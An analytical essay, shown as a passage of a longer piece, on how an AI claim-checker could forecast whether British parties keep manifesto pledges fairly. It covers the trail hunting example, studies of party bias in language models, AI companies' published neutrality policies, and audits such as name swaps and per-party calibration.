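| Possible delay in the Lords | The Hunting Act 2004, which the Commons passed without the Lords' consent |
| 86 percent | 494 of 575 pledges, counted by Thomson and colleagues |
| Open pledges do worse | Duval and Pétry's figures for Canada and Quebec |
| 40 to 80 percent | A starting range of 50 to 65 percent, updated with likelihood ratios from 0.75 to 2 |
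| The untested method | The lack of a record worth about 220 independent forecasts |
| The effect of a government bill | An assumed likelihood ratio of 10 |
| Whether ministers mean it | Nothing in the pledge data |

The sentence about October will go out of date first, because Defra's summary of the responses is due by the end of the year. Full Fact reports that Burnham has also promised a ten-year plan for Britain "later this year". The checker should recalculate the estimate if the plan commits the government to a bill by a certain date, but keep the answer the same if the plan doesn't mention trail hunting, since a plan for the whole country could easily leave out a pledge this small.

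## Treating parties alike

Suppose Labour, the Conservatives and Reform UK all make the same pledge at the next British general election, and a user asks a claim-checker how likely each party is to keep it if it wins a majority. Labour would already be in office, so the checker starts from 86 percent. The Conservatives would be returning from opposition (an odds ratio of 0.75), which gives 82 percent. Reform UK has never governed (an odds ratio of 0.54), which gives 77 percent.

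The evidence supports each number, but a Reform voter will notice that the checker rates Reform least likely to keep an identical promise. Junior coalition partners also keep fewer of their pledges than the prime minister's party does, and globalization makes pledges harder to keep mainly for parties on the left. A checker that uses all these facts will be more accurate, but it will rate the same promise differently depending on which party makes it.

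### Which facts about a party to use

The argument for using every valid predictor is that the user asked for the best available estimate. If the past pattern holds, a checker that gave both parties 81.5 percent would be 4.5 points too low for Labour and 4.5 points too high for Reform. Voters deciding whether to trust a newcomer would get a figure that the developer knew was too high.

Ignoring one modest factor reduces accuracy only slightly, though. An error of 4.5 points adds 0.045², or about 0.002, to the Brier score. Ignoring a party's role in a coalition has a larger effect. In the earlier example, the prime minister's party had a 62 percent chance of keeping a pledge and a junior partner had a 47 percent chance. A single estimate of 54.5 percent for both would be 7.5 points off for each and add about 0.006.

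Leaving out ideology might reduce accuracy about as much as leaving out experience. If left-wing parties in a globalized country keep 55 percent of their pledges and otherwise similar right-wing parties keep 65 percent, predicting 60 percent for both adds 0.0025 to the average squared error. So we need some reason other than accuracy to use experience and drop ideology.

The best reason for a checker to ignore a party's ideology is that ideology is partly a proxy for obstacles the checker can look up. Left-wing parties tend to promise more regulation and spending, which are more likely to conflict with trade rules or the interests of international companies. The checker can look for those conflicts in each pledge, whichever party made it. The Conservatives' net migration target conflicted with EU law and drew objections from employers, and a checker that relied on the party's ideology would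 have underestimated these obstacles.

A forecast can also influence an election. If a widely used chatbot gave left-wing parties lower odds of keeping their pledges because they were left-wing, those parties could lose votes, and it might take years to find out that the adjustment was wrong.

A middle course is to use and disclose institutional facts, such as experience in office and coalition role, but leave out ideology. The table compares this approach with the alternatives.

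| Policy | Effect on calibration | Likely complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Use every valid predictor | Best, if the old effects still hold | "You marked my party down for its politics." |
| Use institutional facts and disclose them | Slightly worse, if ideology matters beyond the obstacles to each pledge | "You marked my party down for being new." |
| Use no facts about the party | Too high for newcomers and junior partners, too low for incumbents | "You gave an untried party the same number as mine." |

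The middle course seems best because the checker can answer the complaint with facts that voters of any party can verify: "The estimate is 77 percent instead of 86 because Reform UK has never governed, and new governing parties have kept fewer pledges." The same adjustment would apply to the Greens, who are on the other side of politics.

The complaint is still partly justified. An adjustment for experience mostly affects parties outside the political mainstream, because parties that have never governed are often outside it. All five governments behind the British rate were Labour or Conservative, so the 0.54 comes entirely from other countries. Some former Conservative ministers have also joined Reform, so it's debatable whether the party is inexperienced. The checker should therefore show the estimate with and without the adjustment.

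The trail hunting estimate already includes the adjustment for coming from opposition, which would have been the same for the Conservatives.

### What current models do with a party's name

A forecast can be biased even if the developer leaves ideology out of the calculation, because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about every large party, and that text may influence the result.

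Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how models describe parties' positions when the evidence is poor. They took policy statements and parties' explanations of their positions from official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections, covering seven German and eight Dutch parties. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash for a party's position on an issue and supplied a passage of evidence. In different versions, they removed the relevant passage, made it vague, added one that contradicted it, surrounded it with irrelevant text or replaced it with an opposing party's position.

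Three smaller models then answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response was faithful to the evidence, whether it was impartial, and whether its confidence suited the evidence. The researchers call the last of these "epistemic calibration". Unlike calibration in forecasting, it doesn't compare probabilities with outcomes.

In Germany, Claude scored 91.8 percent overall, GPT 91.3 and Qwen 86.6. With clear evidence, the average was 97 percent, and scores for individual parties ranged only from 94 to 99. Irrelevant or swapped passages hardly changed the scores. The average fell to 86 percent when the evidence was missing, 85 when vague and 80 when contradictory.

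The models also treated the parties less equally when the evidence was poor. Across the test conditions, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated party was 4.7 points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. The gaps were largest when the evidence was missing. In that case, GPT always declined to state a position. Claude and Qwen usually flagged the missing evidence but often answered from memory anyway. Qwen did this most for the left-wing party Die Linke, which scored 28 points below the other parties.

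When the models answered from memory, 93 percent of Claude's answers and 79 percent of Qwen's matched the party's real position. A forecaster can't rely on a model's memory for open pledges, because their outcomes aren't in any model's training data. A model that predicts an outcome from its impression of the party is using the party's reputation as evidence.

The models rarely praised or criticized a party, but they toned down party rhetoric, especially that of the far-right AfD and Die Linke. When Peters and colleagues replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score on this measure improved most. This finding is less certain than the others because the judging models' ratings differed most on toned-down language, no human checked those ratings, and the Dutch test didn't show the same effect of names.

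Earlier chatbots did much worse. Peters and colleagues cite evaluations from 2024 and 2025 that found deviations of 25 to 54 percent from parties' official positions, which varied by party. None of this work tested forecasts about pledges, but it suggests that developers should check for party bias where there is little evidence, as is usual for a pledge early in a term.

In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election for support of environmental protection and climate policy. For the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey, the models' rankings closely matched the experts', with rank correlations of 0.82 for the environment and 0.86 for climate.

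But the models rated the parties greener than the experts did, by 0.74 points for the environment and 0.83 for climate on a five-point scale. Corti and Siraj think this is mainly because manifestos describe what parties promise, while experts also consider what parties do. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave different ratings based on the same sentences. On the environment, Claude's ratings were 0.48 points above the experts' and the other two models' were 0.87 above.

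The models were prompted not to infer a party's position from its name, but each batch of sentences had the name at the top. Corti and Siraj plan to repeat the test with the names hidden, which is the right way to find out how much the models relied on them.

A claim-checker can hide party names at some stages too, since it doesn't need them to decide whether a sentence is a testable pledge or whether a new law meets the criterion. For a forecast, the developer can replace the name with the relevant facts, such as "governs alone, previously in opposition". Hiding the name won't always work, because a model may well recognize Labour's manifesto from "We will ban trail hunting". It can also do harm. In the German test, GPT and Qwen were worse at handling vague evidence about BSW, a party founded in 2024, when its name was hidden.

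### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor. The company's usual test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Another model compares the answers. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics.

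| Model | Even-handedness | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2025 |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, although two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude in its 2025 results. All the models in the table now have successors. Anthropic notes that developers who build products on Claude don't have to follow its even-handedness standards, so a claim-checking service needs its own rules and tests. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to convey more or less confidence than it has.

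The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users toward an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission". It calls for evidence on factual questions and generally for context without a stance on moral ones. Under that rule, a chatbot can estimate whether Labour *will* ban trail hunting but shouldn't take a side on whether it *should*.

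OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, and lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among the behaviors the company tries to train. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false premises. The question "Why did Labour break its promise on trail hunting?" falsely assumes that the promise has been broken, since the deadline for keeping it hasn't passed.

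OpenAI has also measured political bias in its models, using about 500 questions on 100 topics. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models, and that emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is of little use for judging a claim-checker, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. The test also left out web search, which a claim-checker relies on.

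Google's overview of its Gemini app describes a default similar to those in the other companies' policies. On subjective topics, the app should offer several perspectives unless the user asks for a particular one.

Models don't always follow these policies. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, but less often for rules such as the one against political manipulation.

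Users may also see bias, whatever the developer's tests show. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly thought some of the most popular models leaned left. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Perceived slant is worth fixing, but not by moving an accurate forecast toward 50 percent.

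### Swapping the party's name

The simplest audit for party bias is to change only the party's name. OpenAI gives a similar example from education, in which students called Mike and Maria submit the same proof and should get the same score.

Suppose a developer writes 200 invented pledges that either Labour or the Conservatives could plausibly make. Each comes with the same evidence and the same institutional facts, including who is in office. The checker gives an average probability of 74 percent with Labour's name and 70 percent with the Conservatives'. If the differences for individual pledges have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95 percent range for the average difference is:

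4 ± 1.96 × 12 / √200

This gives a range of about 2.3 to 5.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. About 125 pledges would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

The average can hide bias in both directions. If the checker favors Labour by 10 points on health and the Conservatives by 10 points on defense, the differences may cancel out. The developer should also report the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction, and compare it with the difference between the checker's answers when it gets the same question twice with the same name. An average difference of 8 points after a swap would be worrying if repeated answers normally differ by 3.

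The pledges need to be chosen carefully because some would be surprising from a particular party. If the Conservatives promised to abolish private schools, a lower probability might reflect reasonable doubt about whether they would want to do it. Swapping in a party that has never governed is fair only if the developer expects the checker to use the facts in the prompt and ignore other information about the real party.

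The developer can test loaded questions the same way. "Will Labour finally ban this cruel sport?" and "Will Labour really attack the countryside?" should get the same probability of a ban.

### Comparing calibration by party

A checker that gave every pledge an 86 percent chance of being fulfilled would pass the swap audit, so the developer also needs to compare forecasts with outcomes separately for each party.

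In this example, two parties each made 200 pledges. Party A governed alone and kept 160 of them. Party B was a junior coalition partner and kept 120.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges kept | 80% | 60% |
| First checker's average forecast | 80% | 60% |
| First checker's error | None | None |
| Second checker's average forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Second checker's error | 10 points too low | 10 points too high |

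A test for equal averages alone would reject the first checker and approve the second, even though the second is wrong about both parties and its errors favor Party B. Equal averages are a sensible goal only when the parties face the same conditions and make equally difficult pledges. The fairer test is whether the gap between forecast and outcome is the same for both parties. A checker whose forecasts are 10 points too high for both is overconfident without favoring either party.

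Party B could object even to the first checker, because the 120 pledges it kept had an average forecast of 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for Party A's kept pledges. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that some unfairness of this kind is unavoidable when two groups have different success rates. An imperfect forecast that is calibrated for each group cannot also have the same average for both groups' successes and the same average for both groups' failures. A claim-checker should choose calibration, because users will read its number as a probability.

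Testing calibration by party takes much longer than running a name-swap test. With 200 independent pledges for each party, the margin of error for the difference between the two parties' calibration gaps is about 9 points either way. But at the correlation estimated earlier for pledges by one British government, 200 pledges provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones, so the margin for a single party's gap is about 15 points. After one Labour term, nobody could distinguish a checker that was 10 points too pessimistic about Labour from an unbiased one that had assessed pledges by an unusually successful government.

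A developer can get results sooner by combining data on similar parties, such as newcomers or junior coalition partners, from several countries, and by testing short-term milestones. The developer can run the swap audit before releasing the checker and again whenever the model changes.

### Which pledges get checked

Both audits take the list of pledges as given, so a checker can pass them and still mislead voters. Suppose two parties each made 100 pledges and kept 70. The checker publishes 20 verdicts on each party. For one party it happens to choose 10 kept pledges and 10 broken ones, and for the other 16 kept and 4 broken. All 40 verdicts are correct, but readers would think one party kept 50 percent of its promises and the other 80 percent.

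Labour's pledges on animals show how easily the choice of pledges could skew a party's record. A checker that looked only at trail hunting, trophy imports and snares would correctly report that Labour had promised three bans and delivered none. But Full Fact's much longer list has four times as many pledges achieved as not kept.

Users can create this kind of bias without meaning to, because they are more likely to ask about a promise in the news. An organized campaign could also create it by sending hundreds of questions about one party's failures. A checker of government pledges will also publish far more verdicts on the party in office than on its opponents, who have had no chance to carry out their programs.

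The model that searches for pledges can also introduce bias. In the green manifesto study, GPT-4o classified about 4 percent of the 23,932 sentences as relevant, compared with 23 percent for Claude and 25 percent for Gemini on the same sentences. A pledge detector as strict as GPT-4o would leave most pledges off the list, and if it detected pledges better in one party's style of writing, it would leave out more of the other party's. The developer should compare the detector's recall for each party against a list compiled by people.

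Missing evidence can have the same effect. Peters and colleagues could test BSW on only 17 of 38 statements because the voting guide had no explanation from the party for the rest. A checker that drops every pledge it can't find evidence about will probably drop more from small parties that newspapers seldom cover.

The best protection is to list all the testable pledges before looking at outcomes, then check all of them or a random sample. If the true fulfillment rate were 70 percent, a checker that judged a random 100 of Labour's nearly 300 measurable pledges would usually get a result within about 7 points of that. The checker should sample other parties' programs the same way and publish the full lists, so that anyone can see what it left out.

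A chatbot can't choose which pledges people ask about, but it can avoid combining its answers into a score. If a user asks whether Labour keeps its promises, the chatbot should use a complete count or a random sample of the party's pledges, even if most recent users asked about trail hunting.
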